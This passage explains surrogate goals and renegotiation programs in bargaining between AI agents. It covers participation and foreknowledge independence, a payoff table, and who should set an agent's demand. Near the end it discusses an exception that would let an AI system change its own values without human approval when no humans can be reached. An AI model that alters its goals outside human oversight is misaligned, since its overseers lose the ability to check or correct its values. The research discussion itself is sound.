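A player considering joining may fear that the others will then bargain harder, whether or not they join too. The paper's result requires that players not believe this. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the reasoning behind these non-punishment assumptions. If A offers the fallback only to a side that doesn't bargain harder because of the offer, then B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder to take advantage of it.

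This argument assumes that B looks closely at A's offer. James Faville and Lukas Finnveden, whom the Center credits with the objection, point out that B might look only at whether A uses such schemes, because B fears that a program that responds to details is easier to exploit. If B bargains harder against everyone who uses these schemes, A could lose by using one.

Finnveden also found a mistake in the 2024 version of the program, which offers the fallback unconditionally. B could then accept only the replacements that favour it, knowing it would still get the fallback if A refused them all. The obvious fix is to make the offer conditional. The Center expects this to work but has not formally confirmed it, so the limit on losses is still somewhat provisional.

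The result also assumes that the players choose their programs independently, but a player who announces its program first may influence the others' choices. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but it wants to check that too.

B can join safely only if it can verify that A would have demanded 50 percent even if B had stayed out. This might be easy to check for two short programs on a server, but for a large neural network it may be as hard as any of the commitments Leskelä doubted.

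### Demanding 60 percent instead of 50

A renegotiation program does not change the original demand, but a player who expects to use one may start with a higher demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It has defined two conditions that an opponent might set before joining the renegotiation.

Participation independence means that the agent demands the same amount whether or not the opponent joins. Foreknowledge independence means that the agent demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't join. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. In the Center's example, the agent demands 60 percent whether or not the opponent joins, but would have demanded 50 percent had it known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't.

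A numerical example shows why an agent might do this. Suppose the opponent always accepts an even split of 100 but accepts a demand for 60 only nine times in ten, and that each side loses 100 in a conflict. The table gives the agent's average payoff.

| | Agent demands 50 | Agent demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict costs each side 100 | 50 | 44 |
| A replacement worth 0 prevents the conflict | 50 | 54 |

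The scheme raises the agent's demand from 50 to 60 once the agent thinks the opponent is more than 60 percent likely to join.

If the demand is 60 either way, the opponent averages 36 by joining and 26 by staying out, so he should join. This is the Center's argument for participation independence. But he would have had 50 if nobody had invented the scheme. The bandits were in the same position. Each gained 1 by leaving their guns at home, but they all ended up worse off. A caravan that treats toy guns as real ones meets a condition much like participation independence. If it also resists no more than it would have in a world without toy guns, it comes close to foreknowledge independence.

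In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, participation independence and the belief assumptions are enough for each player to prefer joining. The Center thinks the case for also requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One argument for requiring it is that a scheme meant to prevent conflicts could otherwise cause some. If the agent raises its demand to 60 in the hope that its opponents will join, and they never do, it fights one in ten of them, and each side loses 100 in each fight. If it had demanded 50, it would have reached a deal with all of them.

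### Who should set the demand, and when

The two conditions lead to different advice about what to leave to the agent. If opponents only require participation independence, the principal can set the demand herself, even at 60, as long as it doesn't depend on whether they join.

If they also require foreknowledge independence, it matters who sets the demand. A principal who expects the harm to fall on the surrogate goal counts a clash as 0, so she compares 54 with 50 and orders her agent to demand 60. An agent that already holds the surrogate goal counts the same clash as −100, so it compares 44 with 50 and demands 50, as it would have done without the scheme. She should therefore give the agent the goal first and let it set the demand afterwards. Oesterheld's separation of the decisions requires that whoever makes the later one cares about the result.

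Decisions made before the negotiation matter as well as the demand itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a remark by Oesterheld about a person who will hand his resources to an AI system in 20 years. If he makes many choices differently in the meantime because he knows the system will use surrogate goals, such as how to train it, the arrangement is at risk of failing. A developer who trains a negotiator to be tougher, because conflicts will be harmless by the time anyone uses it, has in effect raised its demands in advance, as has a client who picks an aggressive lawyer.

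A rule made for other reasons can also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center imagines developers who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. But the system would have to judge whether a change qualified, and a badly designed system might get that wrong. Giving the system a surrogate goal before deployment, while people can still check it, would make the exception unnecessary.

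Handing over the later decisions is hardest when the agent can't make its own commitments credible. An agent with a surrogate goal may conclude that it should commit to a firm demand or to refusing all threats, but nobody would believe it. The principal could make that commitment credible, but she has too little to lose from a conflict. One solution is for the agent to choose the commitment and the principal to bind it to that choice. She would have to promise in advance not to change the agent's choice, and the opponent would have to be able to check that she hadn't.
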